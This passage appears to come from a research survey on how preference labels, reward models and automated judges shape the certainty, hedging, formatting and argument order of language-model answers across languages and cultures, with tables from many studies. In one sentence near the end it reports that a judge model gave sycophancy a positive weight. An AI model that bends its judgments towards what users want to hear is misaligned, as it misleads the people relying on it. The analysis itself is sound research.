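The convention argument predicts this kind of mistake, but all the workers were native English speakers, so a confident tone might fool people in any culture. The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they did their own checking. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, which could mean that people reward an assertive tone or that good answers strike them as assertive.

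A year later, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the origin of overconfidence in language models. They took a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project and gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's", without the city. These were the average rewards:

| Opening | Average reward |
|---|---|
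| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Booster | 0.82 |
| Hedge | −1.86 |

With these rewards, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a plain answer beats a boosted one 96% of the time and a hedged one more than 99% of the time. The gaps may be smaller for complete answers, which developers use to train reward models, because these fragments were not answers to any question.

The labels behind this reward model had a much milder bias. Across four datasets, hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones, and boosters in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than boosted text, but chose plain text 9% more often than boosted text. So labellers were biased against hedges but not towards boosters.

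Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, produced more hedges than boosters. Models trained on preferences did the reverse. In the GPT-3 family, a version trained only to follow instructions still produced more hedges, like the base model, which suggests that the change came with preference training.

Boosters increased even though the labels didn't favour them over plain statements. The prompts may explain this, since 40 of the 49 asked the model to say how certain it was, and a booster is the easiest way to do that for a model that has learned to avoid hedges.

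Whatever the cause, 47% of the answers with boosters were wrong, which is poor calibration. Plain statements don't avoid the problem, because American participants in an experiment relied on them nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with boosters. Training with a reward model that penalises hedges therefore makes a language model seem surer, even if it never says "certainly". All the models in this work date from 2023 or earlier, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their results reflect English and an American view of how to interpret certainty.

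### Certainty in newer analyses

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured which traits people's choices favour. One of their sources was Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. An AI annotator read 10,000 English conversations from 2024 and marked which answer in each pair showed a trait more, for example which was more confident. Findeis and colleagues then compared these marks with the visitors' choices:

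strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more than the other. κ measures how far people's choices agree with the trait beyond chance. Since the order of the answers is random, chance agreement is 50%, and κ = 2p − 1, where p is how often people chose the answer that showed the trait more. A strength of 0.10 could mean that the answers always differed in confidence and people chose the more confident one 55% of the time, or that they differed in half the pairs and people chose the more confident one in 60% of those.

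More confident statements predicted people's choices with a strength of 0.10, about the same as factual correctness (0.11), which the AI annotator judged. Admitting limits or uncertainty had a strength of −0.05. The strongest predictors were structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16). Confidence and correctness probably overlap, because a model is less likely to hedge when its answer is correct, and these correlations can't separate their effects.

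Preferences in PRISM and Chatbot Arena were similar for length, confidence and correctness, but PRISM's participants favoured politer and less casual language. The two datasets differed in their participants and also in their conversations, because PRISM asked for controversial topics.

Movva and colleagues took a different approach and let the features emerge from the data. Their program turns the difference between two answers into 32 numbers, most of them zero for any given pair, and a language model then describes in words what each number seems to track. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant. The results for certainty point in several directions:

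| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's labels on helpfulness and harmlessness) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Reddit (votes on people's comments) | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
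| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 |

The HH-RLHF result doesn't measure dislike of hedging alone, because an answer that deflects a question also withholds information, which a labeller in any community could reasonably mark down. Movva and colleagues still see a risk that a reward model trained on these labels would learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, even when the evidence calls for it.

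PRISM's participants apparently wanted the model to engage with abortion or religion without taking sides too firmly. People who dislike "it depends" as an answer about a broken dishwasher may want that answer about abortion. So the labels don't consistently reward certainty. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets would receive conflicting signals, and its score for a hedge would depend on the proportion of each dataset and on how well it recognised the kind of question.

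In Community Alignment, being "direct" raised an answer's chance of winning by 36 points. "Direct" here means staying on topic and giving concrete suggestions, and has little to do with whether an answer says "This plan will lose money" or "You might want to look at the rent again". The result is therefore not evidence that labellers prefer blunt answers.

There is even less evidence on argument order. The traits that Findeis and colleagues found most and least encouraged in the Arena data concern formatting, length, certainty and manner, and the main features that Movva and colleagues discuss are similar. The closest thing to a finding on order is "prefix bias", the disproportionate influence that the early part of an answer has on people's choices. *compar:IA* lists it among the known problems of preference data. An opening that states the conclusion might benefit from this bias, but so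 might a polite or simply fluent one.

### Answers that nobody offers

Preference labels can show that raters prefer a style only if the answers they compare differ in that style. This is the distinction between measurable and expressed preferences. The way a dataset's designers generate the answers therefore limits what anyone can learn from the dataset.

PRISM sampled its answers from 21 models. Movva and colleagues found that these answers differed in tone, style and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment used one model and asked it for four responses that "represent diverse values". Its answers differ less in style and more in topic and outlook, for example in whether they recommend eco-friendly options.

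Zhang and colleagues designed it this way because ordinary sampling had left out many values. They asked 15,000 people in the five countries to choose among answers to everyday prompts, and gave the same prompts to 21 models. Choices varied widely within every country. The models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of human preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, when a model produced four answers in the usual way, none expressed traditional values, or none emphasised economic and physical security.

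That experiment concerned values, but models could be just as alike in form, for example by nearly always putting the conclusion first. Premise 3 is that the people and models behind the labels share conventions. The models that write the candidate answers may matter as much as the people who choose between them.

### What happens to a minority's taste

Even when the answers differ, a pooled score can hide disagreement among annotators. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers in paragraphs were 48 percentage points less likely to win than answers in bullet points. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs, and individuals differed more on this preference than on any other.

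A simplified example shows what a reward model does with such a split. Two answers are equally good, and only one has a certain style. For 80% of raters the style adds 1 to the answer's reward, and for the other 20% it takes 1 away. If everyone labels the pair, the share of choices for the styled answer is:

0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−1) = 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.269 ≈ 0.64

To fit these choices, a single reward scale has to give the style a bonus of ln(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.57. That is too small for the majority and has the wrong sign for the minority.

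Now suppose the answer without the style is better by 0.5 on the same scale. The reward model still scores the styled answer 0.07 higher. A rater in the minority would value the unstyled answer 1.5 higher and choose it 82% of the time. A model trained to maximise the score will give that person the worse answer in the style they dislike.

The pooled figure of 64% also fits a population in which everybody has the same mild preference of 0.57. An even split between people with strong opposite preferences would produce 50%, the same as a population with no preference. Averages caused the same problem in the grading experiments on Japanese and American essay patterns. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know who made each choice.

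### How models exaggerate the labels

Reward models and automated judges often have stronger stylistic preferences than people do. Findeis and colleagues compared them using MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo labelled each of the same 10,000 pairs. The table gives the strength of three traits, with both sets of human labels in each group:

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
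|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

All the groups share the same preference, which is weakest among the experts and strongest in the model. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model and the non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb. These traits are among the five on which the groups differed most, and the groups differed less on confidence. The table is still a warning for premise 3, since replacing people with an automated judge would strengthen a preference that people already have.

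These findings are also correlations. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring causes by having a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, such as jargon or a list, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. Four reward models and three automated judges then evaluated the same kind of pair.

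Overall, the models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the rate was above 50% for jargon and for vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones), but only about 15% for lists and other structure, which people also liked. Averaged across the five features, a feature's presence had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

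These preferences may come from the reward models' training data. In 2,500 pairs from that data, when only one answer contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% when only one answer was structured. Some of those answers may have won for other reasons, such as more detail, but a reward model trained on them can easily learn to favor jargon instead.

A small reward bonus can also have a large effect. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.18. If two answers are otherwise identical, the one with jargon scores 0.18 higher, so a developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer will always keep that one. Bharadwaj and colleagues count which version scores higher, so a slight preference in the labels can appear as a nearly unanimous one in their results. This matters for premise 4 because a convention that only slightly sways labellers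 could become close to a rule for the model.

Formatting gives the clearest example among automated judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. The score is the share of choices for markdown minus the share for prose:

| Judge | Preference for markdown |
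|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The human sample is tiny, and people on Chatbot Arena tend to choose formatted answers, so people may really prefer markdown. Their preference would have to be much stronger than 57% to match that of most of the models.

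Among the judges, Llama and the two Gemini models favored longer answers that added nothing, Claude slightly favored the shorter ones, and length made little difference to GPT-4o's choices. Developers who use several judges may therefore cancel out a preference for length, but not the preference for markdown, which all the judges share.

### Judges that punish hedges and judges that reward them

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five automated judges on answers that people had already checked for correctness. The researchers added common hedges and boosters to the answers without changing the facts, and asked each judge whether the answer was correct. Most judges penalized hedged answers most, followed by boosted ones, the same ranking Zhou and colleagues found in their reward model.

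The size of the effect depended on the judge. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 90.1% when they had boosters and 47.8% when they had hedges. For the larger Llama 3 70B, hedges lowered acceptance only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges went by whether the answer was correct, not how it was worded.

Some of the hedges were extreme. One answer began by saying it couldn't be definitive, then named an actor. The judges had the right answer in front of them and were asked to check the content, though a judge might reasonably hesitate to call such a hedged answer correct. In another test comparing two models' answers, adding hedges to the stronger model's answers switched over 30% of the judges' preferences to the weaker model.

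A more recent result goes the other way. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, studied answers about images. They took 96 answers from an older model and changed wording such as "there is" to "there appears to be". They also added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Three current judges then scored both versions:

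| Judge | Original | With added wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 |

All three increases were statistically significant. The judges also said that fewer answers described something absent from the image, but only one to three fewer out of 96.

Liang and colleagues then looked at VLFeedback, a large collection of answers about images that automated judges had labelled. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones, and 1.85 times as many uses of "appears to be". When they trained a model on these labels with direct preference optimisation, its answers contained 2.3 times as many hedges as before. This is strong evidence for premise 4, because the labels favoured hedging and the model trained on them hedged more. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern in English text.

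Liang and colleagues treat the higher scores as a bias towards style. That is clearly right for the added openings, which don't describe the image, but less clear for the hedges, which they added at the same time. The judges thought more than half of the original answers described things that weren't there. For a model that is so often wrong, "There appears to be a dog" is better calibrated than "There is a dog", and a judge could fairly penalise it less when there is no dog.

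Hedging every claim, like giving every answer the same probability, doesn't help readers decide what to check. Rewarding hedging wherever it occurs is no better at producing calibrated answers than penalizing it.

The conflicting results probably reflect the task and the judge more than any culture. A trivia answer is either right or wrong, so a judge who has the correct answer may read a hedge as a failure to commit, whereas careful image captions often contain phrases such as "seems to be". The judges also come from different years. Premise 4 still holds, because reward models and trained models do absorb habits of wording, but the labels don't all favour one English standard of certainty.

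### Judges and other languages

When automated judges read a language other than English, they may adopt the standards of its speakers. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) used emails by learners of Japanese and native speakers' rewrites of them. The content was the same, so differences in the ratings should come mainly from the language.

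More than 1,500 native speakers each read one email, without information about its writer, and rated the writer on five-point scales. They rated learners 1.11 points lower for fluency and clarity, 0.57 lower for competence and intelligence, and 0.49 lower for warmth and trustworthiness. Six language models, also without information about the writers, rated the learners lower on all three. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.95 points lower for fluency and 0.62 lower for competence. For warmth, the gap was smaller in all six models' ratings than in people's.

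Unlike the Japanese raters, the models also treated learners differently according to their first language on most scales. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models respond to small differences in the text that people overlook. Such a model might respond to an unfamiliar way of ordering an argument even if most human readers wouldn't notice it.

These are ratings of people who wrote emails, so they don't show that a judge would prefer one chatbot's answer to another. Fluency also differs from conventions of argument, since a reader who admires indirect Japanese prose may still find a learner's grammar hard to follow. But the result resembles the essay experiments in which language mistakes lowered marks for content. It also doesn't fit well with the idea that models apply English norms everywhere, because here they reproduced a Japanese attitude.

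English does have an advantage when judges compare answers in different languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had seven judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. When the question was in English and the two answers were in different languages, most judges favoured the English answer, right or wrong. When the question was in the other language, some judges favoured English and others favoured the language of the question.

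Labellers usually compare answers in the same language, so this bias would seldom decide a preference label. Differences in accuracy between languages are a more serious problem for training. When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were larger in subjects such as psychology and business than in mathematics. A judge that struggles to tell which Swahili answer is correct has less besides form on which to base its choice, though the experiment didn't test whether it then relies on form more.

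### Comparing labellers from different countries

Most of these analyses pool everyone's choices, so they can't show whether people from different communities would choose differently. A proper test needs people from several countries to compare the same answers, and those answers must differ in the style under study. Each of the main datasets meets only some of these conditions.

Community Alignment has suitable annotators for some comparisons between countries. The dataset records each annotator's country, and at least ten annotators judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. But the answers are fairly uniform in style, and the five countries covered don't include Japan, China, Korea, Finland or Germany, which supply much of the research on argument order.

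PRISM's answers vary in style and it records each participant's country, but the participants wrote their own prompts. If Mexican and British participants preferred different styles, the reason might be that they asked about different things. PRISM also has only about 8,000 conversations across 75 countries, an average of 107 per country. Researchers would need nearly 400 independent choices from each of two countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 60% of people preferred a style in one and 50% in the other.

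*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trained separate reward models for different countries on PRISM. The researchers used survey questions to check whether each model gave higher rewards to the opinions more common in its country. This tests whether a reward model has learned a country's opinions, which may have little to do with how people there like an argument to be ordered.

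HelpSteer3-Preference has annotators in more of the relevant countries, but they worked on different tasks. Its annotators in Japan labelled multilingual prompts almost exclusively, while many annotators in Canada labelled general ones. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from country, language or type of question.

Movva and colleagues came closest to the test when they used Community Alignment to check whether each feature's effect on people's choices varied with the annotator's country, age, gender, education or politics. Countries differed most clearly in whether people who asked for a draft preferred unstructured prose to an outline or a formal letter template. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2 times in 10 billion.

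That is good evidence that a preference about form can vary by country. But the published result doesn't show which countries preferred prose or how large the difference was, and in a big dataset even a small difference can be highly statistically significant. Movva and colleagues also removed all non-English prompts, so the result may not hold for a Brazilian who writes to a chatbot in Portuguese.

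The other significant differences between countries concerned content, such as support for cautious choices that respect authority. Countries did not differ significantly in their preference for making an answer depend on the person's circumstances, the feature closest to a hedge. Preferences between paragraphs and lists varied significantly with education, age and gender, but not with country. If other features of style follow that pattern, a dataset with labellers from many countries could still represent mainly the tastes of people with similar schooling.

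## Whether models write in one style whatever the language

If reward models score one convention higher than others, language models trained on those scores should write in it. But a uniform style wouldn't prove that preference labels produced it, because models also learn how to write from the text and example answers used earlier in training.

### Model essays and newspaper essays

The most detailed evidence on argument order comes from essays in English. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and models on the same questions. The human essays, all from American publications, were 1,039 short pieces from 195 debates in *The New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in *Boston Review*. Five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax, wrote 23,381 essays.

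Gemini 3 Flash then labelled every paragraph by its role in the argument, such as thesis, support or proposal, and by its type of writing (argumentation, exposition, narration or description). In both collections, the models were more likely than people to open with a thesis, move into support and end with a proposal. In the *Times* debates, a proposal came straight after a supporting paragraph 29.4% of the time in model essays and 12.3% in human ones. People more often followed one supporting paragraph with another (50.5%, against 36.0% for the models).

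The pattern was looser in longer essays. The sequence of thesis, support and proposal in three consecutive paragraphs was more than three times as common in the models' *Times* essays as in the human-written ones, but it was rare in the longer *Boston Review* essays, whether by models or humans.

The human essays are American opinion writing, so the models' different style isn't simply "the American style". It is closer to what schools teach than to what these professionals do. Braddock similarly found that magazine essayists often ignored the rule about topic sentences. The Chinese companies' models also wrote in English here, so their essays are weak evidence of how they would argue in Chinese.

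The model essays tended to state their position earlier than the human essays did, but less firmly. In debates with two clear sides, 63.4% of the model essays took a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human essays.

Asking for variety changed the models' arguments more than the structure of their essays. When the models were given only the question, 3.4% of their main arguments were unique within a *Times* debate, compared with 65.3% of the human ones. Kim and colleagues then asked each model for a set of essays that varied the position, supporting arguments and flow as much as possible. The share of unique main arguments within a model's own set rose to between 45% for GPT-5.5 and 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But across the five models, 89.7% of the paragraphs were still argumentation, compared with 71.5% in the human essays, and the models opened with a thesis only slightly less often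 than before.

Asking the models to imitate a particular writer didn't help much. Although each prompt described a real contributor's background, tone and main argument, 89.1% of the resulting paragraphs were argumentation. The human writers used more exposition, which explains something without arguing for it.

The figures for argumentation are more reliable than those for the thesis. Gemini matched the researchers' labels for type of writing, such as argumentation, 91.5% of the time, but matched their final labels for a paragraph's role, such as thesis, only 51.3% of the time. Two of the researchers labelled 83 paragraphs by role and chose exactly the same labels only 54.2% of the time. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between people and models, but Gemini may also detect a thesis more easily in tidy model prose.

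The prompts could also have caused part of the difference. The models had instructions to engage directly with the issue and ground the essay in "evidence and reasoning", but a columnist who opens with a story did not. The result therefore describes how models write when asked for an argumentative essay, and they may organise other kinds of answer, such as one about bread, quite differently.

### Advice in twelve languages

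In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested whether models give different advice in different languages. They took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language forum and translated them into 12 languages, including Japanese, Arabic, German and Spanish. Eight models answered, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Won and Hu mainly compared two ways of getting, say, a Korean answer. In one, the model read the question in Korean, answered in Korean and then translated its answer into English. In the other, the model read the question in English with the instruction "You are a native Korean speaker" and answered in English. They also tried two other methods to find out where any differences came from.

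They measured tentativeness with a program that counts words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". The table shows the average difference from ordinary English answers, in standard deviations.

| How the model received the question | How it answered | Tentativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Translated into the other language and back into English | In English | +0.01 |
| In the other language | In English | −0.03 |
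| In the other language | In that language, then translated into English | −0.21 |
| In English, with a native-speaker persona | In English | −0.19 |

Translating the question made almost no difference. The persona and writing in the other language each made answers less tentative than ordinary English ones, by nearly the same amount.

The averages are similar only because large differences between individual models cancel out. Claude Opus 4.6's tentativeness fell much more when it wrote in the other language (−0.53) than when it adopted a persona (−0.21), while GPT-4o's fell much more with the persona (−0.50) than in the other language (−0.15). A persona is therefore a poor substitute for seeing what a given model writes in Korean.

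Another difficulty is that translating the answers into English can remove hedges. Claude's results suggest that translation isn't the whole explanation, since its answers were already 0.42 less tentative when it read the question in another language but replied in English. To measure the effect of translation directly, researchers could translate ordinary English answers into Korean and back, then count the tentative words again.

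In Won and Hu's results, answers in Japanese, Korean and Chinese showed the largest average drop in tentativeness, at −0.32. This seems to conflict with Rathi and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4o hedged frequently in Japanese. But Won and Hu's figure combines three languages and eight models, and a polite Japanese sentence ending may have no counterpart in an English word list. Every prompt for advice also told the model to give only the direct answer, without explanation, which would discourage hedging in any language.

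Answers with a persona also used more friendly and positive words than those from the other method, but an automated judge rated them less formal, less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings. In one example, a boyfriend responds to every complaint with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship, while its answer as a "native Korean speaker" suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

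The advice itself also changed with the language. When models had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach, they chose confrontation for 34.1% of the questions in English and 28.8% in the other languages. With a persona, the figure was 32.3%. Won and Hu had no answers from native speakers to compare with, so less confrontational advice in Korean could reflect Korean habits or only a stereotype of them.

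### American emails in Japanese

A model may be able to follow a community's conventions but not do so by default. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to translate into Japanese five emails from American employees to their supervisors. One email made a request, and the others refused an invitation, disagreed, apologised and gave thanks. In one prompt, the researchers asked only for a translation. In another, they said that the reader was a Japanese supervisor and asked for suitable politeness, and in the longest they also explained Japanese business etiquette.

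Two researchers, one of them a native speaker of Japanese, coded the emails for formality, directness and mitigation (softening or strengthening a message). The table shows some of their counts across all five emails.

| Feature | English originals | Translation only | Reader described | Etiquette explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Action framed from the sender's side ("I") | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
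| Intensifiers, often of thanks or apology | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Apology placed before a difficult point | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Self-deprecation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The basic prompt removed the pronoun "I", which Japanese usually omits, but left supervisors on first-name terms with their staff. Describing the reader was enough to fix that. (First names reappear in the last column because the longest prompt called for full names in signatures.)

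Directness hardly changed, but the researchers assigned it only four to six codes in each set of emails, too few to rule out a real shift. They also didn't code whether a request came before or after its reasons, so the results don't show whether GPT-4.5 changed the order of an argument for Japanese readers.

Fifty native Japanese speakers rated the emails for appropriateness on a seven-point scale. The averages were 5.52 for the basic translation, 5.72 when the prompt described the reader and 5.83 when it explained the etiquette. Both longer prompts scored significantly higher than the basic one, but the gains were small, and readers already found the basic translations fairly appropriate.

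### When people write with a model

A model's habits can also affect how people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short texts in English about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, as well as an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the others wrote without them.

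About 53% of the Indian participants' final text came from suggestions, compared with 42% of the Americans'. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, where 1 is the most similar. Indian texts moved towards the Americans' unaided writing more than American texts moved towards the Indians', though both effects were small.

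Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% for texts written unaided to 83.5% for texts written with suggestions. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 36 of the 65 people who received suggestions were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time.

The emails are the most relevant part, because they don't mention national dishes or festivals. But the similarity scores and the classifier's results reflect both content and wording, and Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure argument order, directness or hedging. Two people who accept the same stock opening, such as "I hope this email finds you well", will produce similar emails even if they make their requests in different ways. The experiment also didn't test whether people kept these habits once the suggestions stopped.

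### Where a shared style could come from

Preference labels are one of at least four possible sources of a uniform style. Each calls for a different comparison:

| Possible source | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text, from which a model first learns to continue writing | The base model's writing and human writing in the same language |
| Instruction data, the example answers a model learns to imitate | The same model before and after training on the examples |
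| Preference labels | The same model before and after preference training, using real labels and shuffled ones |
| Translation | Two copies of a model, one trained on examples written in the language and one on examples translated from English |

Shuffling the labels keeps the same answers but removes the information about which ones people preferred. If a habit grew only with the real labels, the preferences would have caused the growth.

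Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, compared versions of one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model from four stages of training by having each continue the same human short stories. They measured how unevenly a story moves between topics, since human writers tend to stay with a subject for a while and then jump. The base model's stories were 8% less uneven than the human ones. The gap was 15% after instruction training, and wider still after preference training and reinforcement learning. After the final stage, the differences in style between continuations of *New Yorker* stories and continuations of amateur stories were more than 90% smaller than those between the human originals.

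Every stage therefore seems to add to the uniformity, starting with pretraining. The change from the base model to the instruction-trained version is hard to interpret, because the base model received only the opening of each story, while the later versions were also told to continue it. Li and colleagues say that their design can't identify which data or rewards were responsible, but they cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data, not pretraining text.

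Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, came closer to separating the causes. They used smaller Olmo 3 models from two lines of training that had the same stages but different data. Models in one line learned to reason step by step before answering, and those in the other learned to answer directly. They had each model answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

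| Stage | Reasoning models | Direct-answer models |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

Instruction data accounted for the largest loss of diversity in both lines of models. Preference training reduced diversity much more in the direct-answer models, which still had more of it left. The direct-answer line started from the reasoning model after its instruction training, so the two lines weren't fully independent. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity on average.

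Preference labels may matter no less than instruction data, because the example answers came from other models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on people's preferences. By imitating those answers, a new model could pick up tastes that labellers expressed years earlier, before it sees any preference labels of its own.

Other comparisons of base and tuned models give mixed results. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the stylistic range of human English. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares four small base models with their tuned versions. It finds no statistically significant change in stylistic divergence and concludes that tuning doesn't make it worse. But the changes ranged from a 14% fall to a thirteenfold rise, so the test was too imprecise to support that conclusion.

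Tuning can also make the same habit more or less common. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that a base Llama model used about 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words and its tuned version used none, while an OpenAI model used 14. If companies' choices can differ this much over punctuation, there is no reason to expect preference training to always produce the same style.

The evidence that labels shape how models write is strongest for hedging. Liang and colleagues showed that training on labels that favoured hedges more than doubled a model's use of them. The evidence for essay structure is less direct. Kim and colleagues compared human and model texts that made the same main argument, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the model's version higher in 84% of debates, and still did so in 78% when they paraphrased the human text. Training a model to raise such scores would encourage more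 writing of this kind. But the texts differed in their supporting points as well as their form, and a reward model trained on preferences about creative writing showed no significant preference between the original human texts and the models'.

Training a model on English example answers translated into Japanese could also teach it to write American-style emails in Japanese, since GPT-4.5's basic translations kept the Americans' first names. Won and Hu's results show that translating the question has little effect on tentativeness, but not what a model would learn from translated answers.

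Li and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in English texts, not where the main claim comes. A direct test would give every version of a model the same questions in English and Japanese and record where each answer puts its conclusion. If the base model often put its conclusion last in Japanese and this pattern disappeared only after training on real preference labels, the labels would be the likely cause. If the base model already put its conclusion first in Japanese, the labels could have strengthened that order but not introduced it.

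## What to do about style in preference labels

A model may put its conclusions first because of its pretraining text, its preference labels or both. Either way, its developers have to decide whether the reward should encourage the habit. They could publish their preferred style as a rule, subtract the effect of style from the scores, adapt the style to each reader, or score style separately from substance.

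### Publishing the standard

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document about how their models should behave. Guo and Wolfe (2026) write in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that OpenAI's Model Spec covers topics such as honesty, factuality, personality and style, and that the company revises it in response to feedback. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) names expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Express uncertainty" among an earlier version's guidelines, which are defaults that users can override.

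Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, lists honesty as part of being "broadly ethical". An outside summary, *Claude's Constitution*, says Anthropic wants honesty that is calibrated and free of "epistemic cowardice", which means staying vague to avoid taking a position. The constitution also bears on directness. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turned the constitution into a list of behaviours that a judge can score, including overstating certainty and giving feedback too harshly or too softly.

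A rule that certainty should match the evidence holds in any community, although the right words differ between languages. What counts as "too harsh" depends more on local norms, so graders from different places could apply the same rule against harshness to the same feedback and disagree.

Publishing a rule partly answers the convention argument. A company that writes "put the conclusion first, because most users are in a hurry" makes no claim about reasoning, and a user who isn't in a hurry can dispute the rule. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it publishes the Spec partly because it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

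Publishing a style rule addresses only part of the complaint. Anyone could buy the English style manuals that Bennett surveyed, but she still objected that journals accepted no other style. Similarly, a user in Lisbon could read the published rule and learn why the chatbot writes as it does, but would still get the same answer.

The labels may also contradict the rule. Gaebler and colleagues gave three models the full text of Claude's constitution, asked them to rank answers by its principles, and estimated how much each behaviour counted in the rankings. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, sycophancy (bending a judgment towards what the user wants to hear) had a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for another model and negative for the third. A company that publishes a standard therefore has to check which behaviours its labels reward.

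### Subtracting style from the scores

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into a ranking of models. To stop models from climbing it through length and formatting alone, Arena introduced style control, which adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models that wrote the answers. Each d is the difference between the answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and γ is the effect of that feature on people's choices. A regression estimates the strengths and effects together. The ranking uses only the strengths, so it estimates which model would win if the answers matched in style. Movva and colleagues used the same kind of adjustment to hold length constant.

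Developers could add terms for argument order and hedging. A term for order would move the 0.85 bonus for conclusion-first answers in the earlier example out of the score and into γ. The adjustment needs no new labels, and it works best for features that carry no information, such as bold type on otherwise identical text.

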